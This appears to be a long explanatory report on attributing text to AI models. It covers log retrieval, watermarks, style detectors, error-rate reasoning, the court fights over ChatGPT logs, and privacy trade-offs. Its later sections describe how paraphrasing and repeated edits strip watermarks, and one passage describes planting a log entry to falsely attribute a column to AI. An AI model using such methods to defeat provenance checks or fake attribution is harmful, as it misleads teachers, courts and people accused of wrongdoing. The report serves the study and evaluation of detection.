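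The search by words did better, which is surprising because a paraphrase changes the words and keeps the meaning. This is probably because different answers to the same question also have similar meanings. The human answers that set the threshold were answers to these same questions, so a method that compares only meaning gives them high scores, which puts the threshold above the scores of many paraphrases.

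To test how the size of the log affects detection, the team used two collections of 15 million AI-written passages, one modelled on Wikipedia and the other on old books from Project Gutenberg. They paraphrased 2,000 passages and searched for the originals by matching words. As the log grew from 1 million passages to 15 million, the detection rate fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent for the books and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent for Wikipedia.

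The search did much worse on short texts. In a log of 2 million passages, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases that were only 20 words long. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at around 50 tokens, or a few sentences. A watermark of the kind described earlier usually needs a long paragraph to be detected.

Unlike watermarking, searching stored outputs does not become less effective as models improve, because whether the log contains a copy does not depend on how well the text is written.

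In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study funded by the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) graded logging, watermarking and three other methods on five-point scales. Logging got the same grade as watermarking for telling AI text from human text, and a better one for surviving edits. Its worst grade was for interoperability, because one developer's log can't identify another's text unless the companies share their logs. The grades are Puccetti's own judgement, and he ran no new tests for them. His table of the most established techniques, completed in January 2026, lists only one logging method, by Krishna and colleagues, so much of the case for retrieval still rests on their 2023 experiments.

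### A log the size of ChatGPT's

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard drive. They assumed 2 billion visits a month, 500 tokens of output per visit, and 5 bytes per token.

That estimate is now far too low. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the number of people who use its models at over a billion a week. If each of them receives 20 answers a week, at 500 tokens per answer, the total is 10 trillion tokens a week, or about 220 terabytes a month. Twenty answers is a guess, but even 100 would take only about 1,100 terabytes a month. Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at more than 100,000 terabytes, so a large company could store this without much trouble.

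An index for searching outputs by meaning would more than double the storage needed. If each vector has 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes, it takes up 4,000 bytes, compared with 2,500 for the answer it represents.

Searching is also practical. In the 2023 experiments, an ordinary processor searched 15 million passages in one second. At 20 answers per person per week, a month's log would hold about 87 billion answers, and the same processor would take about an hour and a half for each query. A thousand processors in parallel would take about six seconds.

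Accuracy is the bigger worry, because every stored answer is another chance for a human text to resemble something by coincidence. As a simplification, suppose that a person's essay has the same small probability p of exceeding the threshold against each of N stored answers, independently of the others. The false positive rate is then

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np

To keep a search's false positive rate at 1 percent, the chance of wrongly matching any single stored answer must be about 1 in 1.5 billion if the developer searches 15 million answers, and about 1 in 9 trillion if it searches 87 billion. The developer can make the chance that low only by raising the similarity threshold for a match, which makes the search miss more paraphrases.

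The probability of a false match varies greatly from essay to essay. ChatGPT's log contains thousands of texts similar to a school essay on the causes of the First World War, but few similar to an essay about the student's grandmother. False accusations would therefore probably cluster on the assignments that schools set most often.

Krishna and colleagues were optimistic about searching larger logs because long texts on the same subject still differ, the search compares a text only with its closest match, and their search method was fairly basic. They also thought that only a developer with a private log could run a test with billions of outputs. Under the assumptions above, a month of ChatGPT outputs would be almost 6,000 times as large as their biggest log, and their detection rate for Wikipedia passages dropped by 10 points when the log grew 15-fold. OpenAI would need to measure the error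 rates on its own log before anybody relied on the answers.

A developer can reduce the problem by searching less of the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a teacher could limit the search to the weeks when students were working on the assignment. Searching only one student's account would help far more, since it might hold a few hundred answers, but the developer must then know which account is hers, and she may have used a friend's.

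### What a log can add to a yes

A text watermark such as Claude's can show that a model was involved and little else. A log entry can also include the time, the prompt and the account that received the output. The account is the best lead a developer could have for the woman in the defamation case. The prompt might show whether a user asked for a false accusation of theft or the chatbot made it up in reply to a harmless question about her.

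Checking the prompt also protects people from a misleading yes. If a student writes her own essay and asks ChatGPT to correct the commas, the log will contain a text almost identical to hers. The essay she hands in will then score close to 1 on retrieval, even though a watermark in it would be faint. Only the prompt, which contains her draft, shows that she did nearly all the writing.

A similar error occurs when a model recites something from its training data. If ChatGPT has ever quoted the Gettysburg Address in full, the search will attribute Lincoln's speech to ChatGPT. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well and discounting texts that appear in both.

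People could also plant a text in the log. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot to repeat a newspaper column word for word, which creates a log entry, and then claim that AI wrote the column. Puccetti considers logging hard for outsiders to imitate because only the developer can write to its database, but this trick makes the developer's own system write the entry. The time of the entry would expose the trick if the newspaper had already published the column, but it would not help an author whose unpublished draft had leaked.

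Finally, a log could support a denial, which a missing watermark cannot. If a developer has stored all of its model's outputs and finds nothing similar to the disputed text, it has good reason to say that the model did not write the text, at least in anything close to its present form. Krishna and colleagues think logs could appeal to developers, who could use them to prove their innocence in lawsuits over harmful text.

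### What is missing from the log

Hardly any developer can have a complete log, because customers expect to be able to keep some things out of it.

Users delete conversations. In 2023, according to Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI kept chats for 30 days to check for abuse, even when users had opted out of having their history stored. With a limit like that, a teacher who asks within a few weeks may get a useful answer, but if a woman discovers a defamatory text a year later, the developer would no longer have a record of it. ChatGPT also offers temporary chats for users who don't want a lasting record.

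Business customers can leave a larger gap in the log. Some buy access under zero-retention contracts, in which the developer promises not to store what they send or receive. If such a customer runs a writing app, the log contains no text from that app, and the app's users may not know which company's model it uses. When customers use a model through another company's cloud, as many do with Claude, the cloud company may hold any record, so the developer would have to ask that company to search too.

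A model can help produce text that it never outputs in its final form. If a user asks a chatbot for a small program that combines ten openings, ten accusations and ten endings into a thousand different posts, the log contains the program but none of the posts.

These gaps are worst for the people the search is meant to catch. A student who plans to cheat can delete the chat or use a temporary one, while a student who used ChatGPT openly for grammar has no reason to do so. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of human authorship. In Puccetti's description of logging, the tool labels a text as human-written whenever no stored output exceeds the threshold, but the accurate label is "no match".

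A complete log is easier to keep in a small, closed system. Puccetti expects schools to increasingly use self-contained chatbots, for instance during exams, with tutors able to read the logs. If students in an exam room have access to no other AI, the school can tell exactly what AI help each of them received.

### The newspapers' fight for ChatGPT's logs

Courts have already had to decide how much of a chatbot's logs a company must keep and who may see them. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other news organisations later joined. They want the logs because these could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. Checking this means searching the stored outputs for a known text, which a duty to confirm or deny would also require.

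In 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. News organisations had requested the order days earlier. According to Futurism, they argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence afterwards. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District Judge Sidney Stein immediately denied the objection, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. OpenAI says it fought the requirement and has since restored users' control over their chats.

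A court order temporarily closed two of the gaps described above, to the detriment of people who had deleted their conversations and had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The next dispute was over how much of the log the newspapers could read. By OpenAI's account, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations, but the dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected this, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, and on 7 November 2025 ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she found the logs relevant both to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times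 had manipulated its evidence.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that the company had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports, and OpenAI complied.

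The newspapers then demanded that OpenAI retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce a further 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

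On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their content in ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI had not yet responded when that article appeared.

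OpenAI's offer to search the 20 million conversations implies that it could look for particular content in a log of that size, which is slightly larger than either log in the 2023 experiments. But the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI to search properly and report everything it found, when a match could cost it money. Any answer a developer gives from its own log has this weakness. A developer that tells a defamed woman it found no match has a similar motive not to find one, and she has no judge to order it to produce the logs.

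### The price in privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work, and the replies often repeat the details. A log built for attribution would have to hold all of this for as long as someone might ask about a text. During that time hackers could steal it, employees could misuse it and, as the newspaper case shows, strangers could obtain parts of it in a lawsuit about something else. According to OpenAI, Anthropic also agreed to hand over five million of its users' conversations in another case.

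The search tool can leak information. A manager who suspects that an employee drafted a complaint with a chatbot can paste in a copy of the complaint to find out. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose limiting access to trusted people such as teachers, returning only a yes or no instead of the matching text, and capping the number of queries.

EU law is also an obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and Puccetti concludes that users could not exercise that right if developers stored every output. He considers this harder to solve than the technical problems. The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content also limits logging.

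Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text justifies temporarily overriding deletion requests, citing the GDPR's exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and legal obligations. The exception for legal claims fits the newspaper case, in which a claim already existed, but it is a stretch to apply it to everyone's conversations in case one matters in a future dispute. The exception for legal obligations would be much stronger if a law required developers to answer questions about their outputs, so the strength of the privacy objection depends partly on how lawmakers write the duty.

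### Ways to store less

A developer could keep the outputs and delete the prompts and account names. Retrieval would work equally well, since it compares only outputs. But the developer could no longer tell the defamed woman which user requested the text, or determine whether a student had the model write her essay or only correct her commas. The outputs would still contain private details. A letter to a divorce lawyer, for example, can identify its sender without an account name. OpenAI removed or masked personal information in the 20 million conversations and still called their disclosure an invasion of privacy, although both judges were satisfied with the safeguards.

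A developer that stored only vectors would hold no readable text, but it would have to search by meaning. In the 2023 tests, that search found 75 to 88 percent of the most heavily reworded GPT2-XL answers, while the search by words found 95 to 98 percent. Vectors precise enough to match a paraphrase would still reveal roughly what a text is about.

Hashes reveal much less than the full text, and hashes of a month's 87 billion answers would take up about 3 terabytes. The developer could catch partial copies by hashing every run of, say, ten words, so a paragraph that a student left unchanged would still match. This takes far more space, and it would miss a thorough paraphrase, which leaves no run of ten words intact. Hashes are not perfectly private, because anyone who obtains the list can hash a text they already have and check whether it appears. The developer can prevent this by mixing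 a secret key into the hash, as it does for a watermark.

A better kind of fingerprint exists for pictures and sound. The software extracts characteristic features, such as the pattern of noise in an image, and stores those. Puccetti notes that this avoids the privacy problems of storing full content, but that researchers have not developed it for text because identifying features are hard to extract from prose.

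Puccetti describes research on another approach, watermarks that carry a longer message, such as a number identifying the user. The developer would then need to store only a table linking these numbers to accounts. But the method would be as vulnerable to rewording as other watermarks, and every email or anonymous post written with the chatbot's help would carry a hidden link to its author.

Encryption could protect a full log from thieves, but not from the developer or a court if the developer holds the key. If each user held the key to their own entries, the developer could search them only with that user's consent, and the person who ordered the defamatory texts would probably refuse. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, which could in principle let a developer compare a disputed text with a log it cannot read. Such computations are far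 slower than ordinary ones, and each query would have to cover billions of entries.

The simplest way for a developer to store less is to delete outputs sooner. Keeping them for thirty days would be enough to check many school essays, but disputes over recordings and defamatory texts often begin later, sometimes because the victim did not know the text existed.

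## What "yes", "no" and "no match" each prove

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a developer's watermark detector, and the developer's model wrote 500 of them. The detector finds 80 percent of the model's essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, which is roughly how OpenAI's detector performs on unedited passages of 200 tokens. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 and 95 of the other 9,500. About 81 percent of the flags are right, but 95 students come under suspicion for essays the model did not write.

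The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many essays the model wrote. If it wrote only 100, the detector flags 80 of them and 99 other essays, so most of the flags are wrong. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI raised this problem about its unreleased text watermark, since even a low false positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of texts.

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 nearly removes the problem. If the detector still found 400 of the model's 500 essays, it would wrongly flag an essay in only about one in ten batches of 10,000, and more than 99.9 percent of its flags would be right. But the essays would have to be long enough for it to keep finding 80 percent, because a stricter threshold takes more words to reach.

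### Why a match proves more than a miss

A match multiplies the odds that the model was involved by

detection rate / false positive rate

and a result of no match multiplies them by

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

If a check matches 80 percent of the model's outputs and 1 percent of other texts, a match multiplies the odds that the model wrote a text by 80, and no match multiplies them by about 0.2. If the other evidence makes a disputed essay as likely as not to be the model's work, a match raises the odds from even to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. No match lowers them to about 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 percent.

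Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 makes a match a thousand times stronger as evidence, but if the detection rate stays the same, "no match" still multiplies the odds that the model produced the text by 0.2. Reducing false accusations usually makes "no match" less informative, because a stricter threshold misses more of the model's own text.

Only a higher detection rate helps. The table assumes even odds beforehand and a false positive rate of 1 percent.

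| What the developer checks | Detection rate | Chance that the model was involved, after "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| A complete log, with a search that finds 98% of what it holds | 98% | 2% |
| The same log with a fifth of the outputs missing | 79% | 18% |
| A watermark that the detector finds in 80% of the model's texts | 80% | 17% |
| OpenAI's watermark in Spanish | 69% | 24% |
| OpenAI's watermark in Romanian | 42% | 37% |
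| A watermark that only half of the model's texts carry | 41% | 38% |
| A watermark that none of the model's texts carry | 1% | 50% |

OpenAI tested its watermark on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages and found the highest detection rate in Spanish and the lowest in Romanian. The company says it can strengthen the watermark in languages where the signal is weak.

To support a denial, a developer needs a log about as complete as the one in the first row. If a fifth of the outputs are missing from the log, a failed search is no better evidence than a missing watermark, however good the search is. Any developer that offers temporary chats or zero-retention contracts has gaps in its log. A developer doesn't need a log if the item is older than the model. For example, Anthropic can deny that Claude wrote a letter published in 2015.

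### Is the false positive rate what the developer says it is?

These calculations are only as accurate as the two rates that go into them, and the false positive rate for a watermark can be wrong. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual mathematics gives an average over all the secret keys a developer might have drawn, but the developer draws one key and uses it for everything. Suppose that 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it. The developer would report the average false positive rate of 1 percent, but if it had drawn one of the bad keys, its actual rate would be 10 percent.

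Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on each of several kinds of text. For OpenAI's textGrain, the average false positive rate stayed close to the advertised 1 percent, but some keys went well above it. The detector for SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use, gets its threshold from a sample of unwatermarked text, so the threshold is reliable only for similar text. On Python code, every key exceeded the advertised rate. These results may not match the error rates of the companies' own detectors, because Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report and inferred which SynthID detector is in use.

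Because students wrote most of the essays themselves, even a small false positive rate can produce many wrong flags. If the university's detector had a false positive rate of 5 percent instead of 1, it would wrongly flag 475 essays, and fewer than half of its flags would be right.

For textGrain and similar methods, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. If the developer flags a text only when the average false positive rate over all keys is 1 in 40,000, then at most 1 key in 200 can have a rate above 1 in 200. Otherwise those bad keys alone would push the average over 1 in 40,000. The developer can then be 99.5 percent sure that its own key wrongly flags no more than 0.5 percent of texts, but it will miss more of its model's output. The stricter threshold doesn't help with SynthID's detector, which lacks the required guarantee for every possible text. Dao and colleagues therefore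 advise against detectors of that type wherever a false accusation would do serious harm.

### One company's models, from one date

Each detector recognises only its own developer's mark, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used has to ask several companies. Each extra check adds to the risk of a false match. If five developers each have a false positive rate of 1 percent, almost 5 percent of honest essays will get at least one false match. If each rate were 1 in 100,000, the teacher could ask all five with little risk.

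The answer also depends on when the text was written. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the EU gave companies until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market. If a student used Claude for an essay in May 2026, before Anthropic marked any text, Anthropic's detector will find nothing, just as it would if she had written every word herself. "No match" therefore doesn't change the odds that she used Claude, as the last row of the table shows.

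The detector cannot determine from the text when it was generated. The teacher has to supply the date, but the student may have generated the text months before handing it in. A useful "no match" report would therefore list the models the check covers and the date from which each model's output has been marked.

### Involvement and authorship

In June 2026 OpenAI told people who found one of its marks in a picture that "the image was generated by OpenAI tools". By November it had changed this to "likely processed by an OpenAI tool", and it now warns that a mark doesn't show whether the model was editing something the user had uploaded. The newer wording is more accurate, because a person can upload a photograph and ask ChatGPT only to remove a lamp post.

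Anthropic similarly says that a watermark in text shows Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point", but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It says that proofreading, translation, summarising and file conversion can all leave a Claude mark on somebody else's work.

A summary, like a translation, carries the full watermark. If a student gives Claude twenty pages of her own notes and asks for a 300-word abstract, Claude chooses nearly every word. The watermark is therefore as strong as it would be if Claude had invented the content, even though every claim is the student's.

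Many writers objected when they learned that their own edited work could carry a mark. EU law gives their complaint some support. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* explains that the EU's marking duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, and that the European Commission's guidelines count grammar correction, spellchecking and translation among the exceptions. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argues that Anthropic marks "exactly the content the law was written to leave alone".

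Stan wrote the day before Anthropic explained that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. A proofread email would probably return "no match", so the criticism is overstated for proofreading. It holds for translations, which Anthropic marks although the law doesn't require it. But exempting them would create a loophole. A student could have an unmarked chatbot write an essay in Spanish, then have Claude translate it into unmarked English. Marking translations does little harm as long as people understand "yes" to mean that Claude was involved, but many will think it means Claude was the author.

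Like the prompts in a developer's log, a signed label on a picture can help show whether a model made the picture or only contributed to it. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the company's checker reports a label as detected only if OpenAI issued the label and it records that AI generated something. The result can also include the model and the time.

### Detectors that judge style

Commercial detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin analyze a text's phrasing, so they need no watermark key and work on text from any model. A teacher could use one on an unwatermarked ChatGPT essay, but the result would show only that some AI was probably involved, not which developer to ask.

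The best AI-text detectors have become much more accurate than the early tools that flagged Shakespeare. Epoch AI, a research group, tested versions from mid-2026 on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or somewhat higher, since several passages came from each author. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an earlier audit by two University of Chicago researchers, also found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. The free, open-source detector it tested wrongly flagged between 30 and 78 percent of human texts, depending on the test.

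Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a more realistic test in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, putting the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program through GPTZero and Pangram. In the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1 to 0.3 percent of essays as AI-written. Because each applicant submitted five essays, GPTZero flagged 0.5 to 1.4 percent of applicants at least once. If the university had also counted Pangram's verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, it would have flagged 6 to 12 percent of those applicants.

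Style detectors also catch plain AI text well. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, and GPTZero missed two. When the models imitated an author's style from five samples, the three detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages, and about a quarter or slightly more of the scientific ones. OpenAI's watermark detector misses 31 to 58 percent of texts, depending on the language, but the tests used different material, so the rates are only loosely comparable. The advantage of a watermark is that it identifies the developer.

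Most of these tests use old writing because nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a recent text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 15 and 9 percent, respectively, of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent authors surely used AI, but the study could not determine how many. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also pick up its habits, and tests on old texts would miss any false flags that result.

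Karr and colleagues also had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve the wording of the abstracts, not just the punctuation, without seeing the rest of the papers. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the reworked older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. AI was involved in the flagged abstracts, but the research and the claims were still the authors' own. Like watermarks, style detectors can show that AI was involved without establishing authorship.

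### Writers with English as a second language

The evidence on false positives for non-native writers is mixed because the tools differ so much. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who took the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's own finding of a significant difference only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. It also notes anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but there is much less data on this.

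Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free, publicly available detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that non-native researchers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company. One of the paper's three authors works there. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts, several flagged fewer than 1 percent, and four flagged more than 99 percent.

Park and colleagues then compared each manuscript with the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The author and content were the same, so a detector that measured only who wrote the text should have given both versions the same result. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17 to 8 percent but raised another's from 25 to 32 percent, so whether polished English helps a writer depends on the tool. The study didn't cover Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin. A school that picks a free detector has much more reason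 to worry about bias than results for the best commercial tools suggest.

### The student's essay

Whether a yes settles the teacher's question depends on the school's rules. If the school forbids all use of AI, a match on a long essay comes close to proving a violation. If it allows help with grammar or translation, the teacher still has to find out what the student asked the model to do. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories, and asking the author to explain the work.

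How much a match proves also depends on why the teacher checked. With an 80 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate, a match means a 99 percent chance that the model was involved if she already had good reason to put the odds at even. If she ran the whole year's essays through the detector and only one in twenty came from the model, a match means an 81 percent chance.

A "no match" result gives an honest student some support, provided the model she is suspected of using marked its output at the time. It cannot clear her, and even a denial based on a complete log would cover only one developer's models.

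### The disputed recording

If a voice-cloning company found its mark in the 25-second clip of Jeremy Moss, its yes would strongly support his claim that somebody fabricated the audio. It would not be quite conclusive, because someone could have cleaned up a genuine recording with an AI tool that marked the result.

A "no match" answer would barely change the odds that the clip is synthetic. Suppose the clip is as likely to be synthetic as genuine, and that one in ten synthetic clips comes from the company Moss asks. If the company's detector finds 80 percent of its own clips and reports no match, the chance that the clip is synthetic falls from 50 to 48 percent. The clip is long enough for OpenAI's checker, which works best on audio of 10 to 60 seconds, but OpenAI tells users not to treat a missing mark as proof that a person made the recording.

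Randy Fine's case is harder, because the surveillance video is genuine and no developer's mark should be in it. The best anyone can get is a series of "no match" results, none of which would rule out his suggestion that it was AI. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora, and lists no mark for video. The voter whose mailbox he went through would do better with a witness and the original file from the camera. Honest answers from developers can help expose a fake, but they do little to prove that a recording is real.

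## Paraphrased text and forged marks

The error rates above apply to model output that nobody has reworded and to writing by people who were not imitating the model. In a dispute, either condition may fail. A student can reword a chatbot's essay until its watermark is too weak to detect, and a forger can add a developer's watermark to text that its model didn't write.

### Why rewording weakens a watermark

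A text watermark lies in the choice of words, so replacing words weakens it. Each replacement can affect several scores, because the detector scores each word together with the words before it. In SynthID-Text, a token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token scrambles up to five scores. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 59 percent of the scores intact (0.9⁵), and replacing a quarter leaves about 24 percent (0.75⁵).

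A green list that depends on only one previous token holds up better. With a quarter of the tokens replaced, about 56 percent (0.75²) of its scores survive. Real editors also tend to rework some phrases and leave others alone, which preserves more of the pattern than scattered changes would.

A developer that searches its log for overall similarity can still find the stored original after the watermark has become too faint to detect.

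### How far detection falls

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrasing 300-token passages that GPT2-XL had written with a green-list watermark. They paraphrased each passage once and set the false positive rate at 1 percent. They counted the meaning as preserved if the paraphrase was at least as close to the original as two human translations of the same paragraph typically are to each other.

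| Rewording | Watermarked passages detected | Paraphrases that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| About 20% of the words | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| About 40% of the words | 85.8% | 98.4% |
| About 60% of the words | 68.9% | 96.9% |
| About 60% of the words, with the content reordered | 57.2% | 94.3% |

Of the methods tested, only the log held up better against rewording than the watermark. The detection rate of DetectGPT, which needs no watermark, fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent under the heaviest rewording.

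Repeated paraphrasing weakens detection further. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) also used passages of about 300 tokens and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. Human raters thought that 77 percent of the repeated paraphrases preserved the content well. Even the log search, which had found every original, found fewer than 60 percent of these texts.

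These experiments used small models and an early watermark. The most relevant recent figures are for OpenAI's textGrain, a commercial system. Rijo reports that it detects about 80 percent of unedited 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but 17 percent once a quarter of the words are changed.

The drop is steep because a detector flags only texts that score above a threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 1 percent puts the threshold at a z-score of 2.33. Detection rates of 80 and 17 percent then correspond to average scores of about 3.2 and 1.4. The edited texts have therefore kept about 43 percent of their signal, but most now score below the threshold. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the length, a text with the same share of edits would need to be about five times as long, a little over 1,000 tokens, for the detector to catch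 80 percent again.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark for models that send each token through only some of their parameters. After another language model had paraphrased the texts, the detector found the watermark in 34.9 percent of texts from the open-weight model OLMoE and 57.0 percent of texts from a DeepSeek model. It flagged at most 1.1 percent of paraphrased texts that had never been watermarked. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.63 on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, compared with 0.13 for two answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt.

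Watermarks can be designed to survive paraphrasing better than existing ones do. *AutoMark* (2026) compared watermarks on 1,000 texts per model and language, at false positive rates from one in a million to one in ten. A design called ConcordMark detected paraphrased text most often, but its strongest version has to run a language model for every check. Another design, which focused on text quality, survived paraphrasing about as well as existing watermarks.

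Other researchers place the pattern in whole sentences instead of single words, so that swapping a synonym matters less. These marks are still vulnerable to changes in the structure of the text, so *AliMark* (2026), which proposes one, also tests it against such changes.

Anthropic's explanations of Claude's watermark give no detection rates. Anthropic says only that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will remove it.

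### Two arguments that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that the problem will get worse as models improve. Their theorem uses the total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text, such as human writers and a model. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, in how often the two sources produce a text from the set. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

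The theorem limits a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector gets this comparison right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts come from each source, even the best possible detector misjudges (1 − TV)/2 of them, or 45 percent in this example, because the text can't be used to tell the sources apart where they overlap.

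A watermark pushes the two sources apart, but paraphrasing can bring them back together. For paraphrased text the bound becomes

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

where TV is now the distance between the paraphrases and human writing. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and a TV of 0.1, a detector can find at most 11 percent of the paraphrases.

The argument assumes that AI text, or a paraphrase of it, comes to resemble human writing. Ordinary AI text has not done so yet, since Pangram caught every simply prompted passage in Epoch AI's test. The passages in which models imitated a particular author are closer to what the theorem describes, and Pangram missed some of them.

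Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, do not need that assumption. They ask whether a "strong" watermark can exist, meaning one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without making the text much worse. They start from the point that a cheating student doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the chatbot's essay, because any other essay that would get the same grade will do.

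If the detector rarely flags text that the model did not write, then only a small share of the good essays on a subject can count as marked under any one key. If someone makes a long series of small changes to the marked essay, each of which leaves it at least as good as before, the essay will eventually have nothing to do with the secret key, and the detector will flag it no more often than it flags human writing.

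The proof assumes that the person making the changes can judge quality, and that small changes can lead from one good essay to essentially any other. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The second fails when a question has only one good answer, but then the model can't place a watermark either, because it has no choice of words.

They also tested the idea on three watermarks in Llama 2, a small open-weight model. The average z-score of the green-list mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5 percent false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average score was about −0.09, slightly in favour of the originals.

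### Where the assumptions break down

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both of Zhang's assumptions. To see whether small changes lead far from the original text, they edited texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each edited text came from. The models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests. The researchers suspect that small edits cannot turn one good text into a very different one, such as *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, without passing through muddled mixtures of the two.

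Automated quality checks were also unreliable. The best one scored 77 percent on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. On average, the edits removed the mark from 26 percent of the texts, but only about 10 percent counted as successes after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse.

This is good evidence that removing a mark was harder in practice than the theorem suggests, but it is weaker than it looks. The test with the two originals shows only that an edited text keeps traces of its content, and a text can keep its plot and still lose its watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a mark as removed only when its score came within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text, which gives a false positive rate of about 2 percent. A developer that accepts one false accusation in 100,000 needs a much higher threshold, so more of the edited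 texts would escape its detector. The reviewers were ten volunteers, and the automated judges were models from 2025 or earlier, which probably judge writing less well than today's models.

Puccetti's study for the European Commission cites the dispute as a reason to give experiments more weight than theory. But experiments can also mislead if the edits are unrealistic. He reports that one watermark remained detectable in as few as 35 tokens after random edits had replaced up to half of them. Zhang and colleagues removed three watermarks, including one of the same type.

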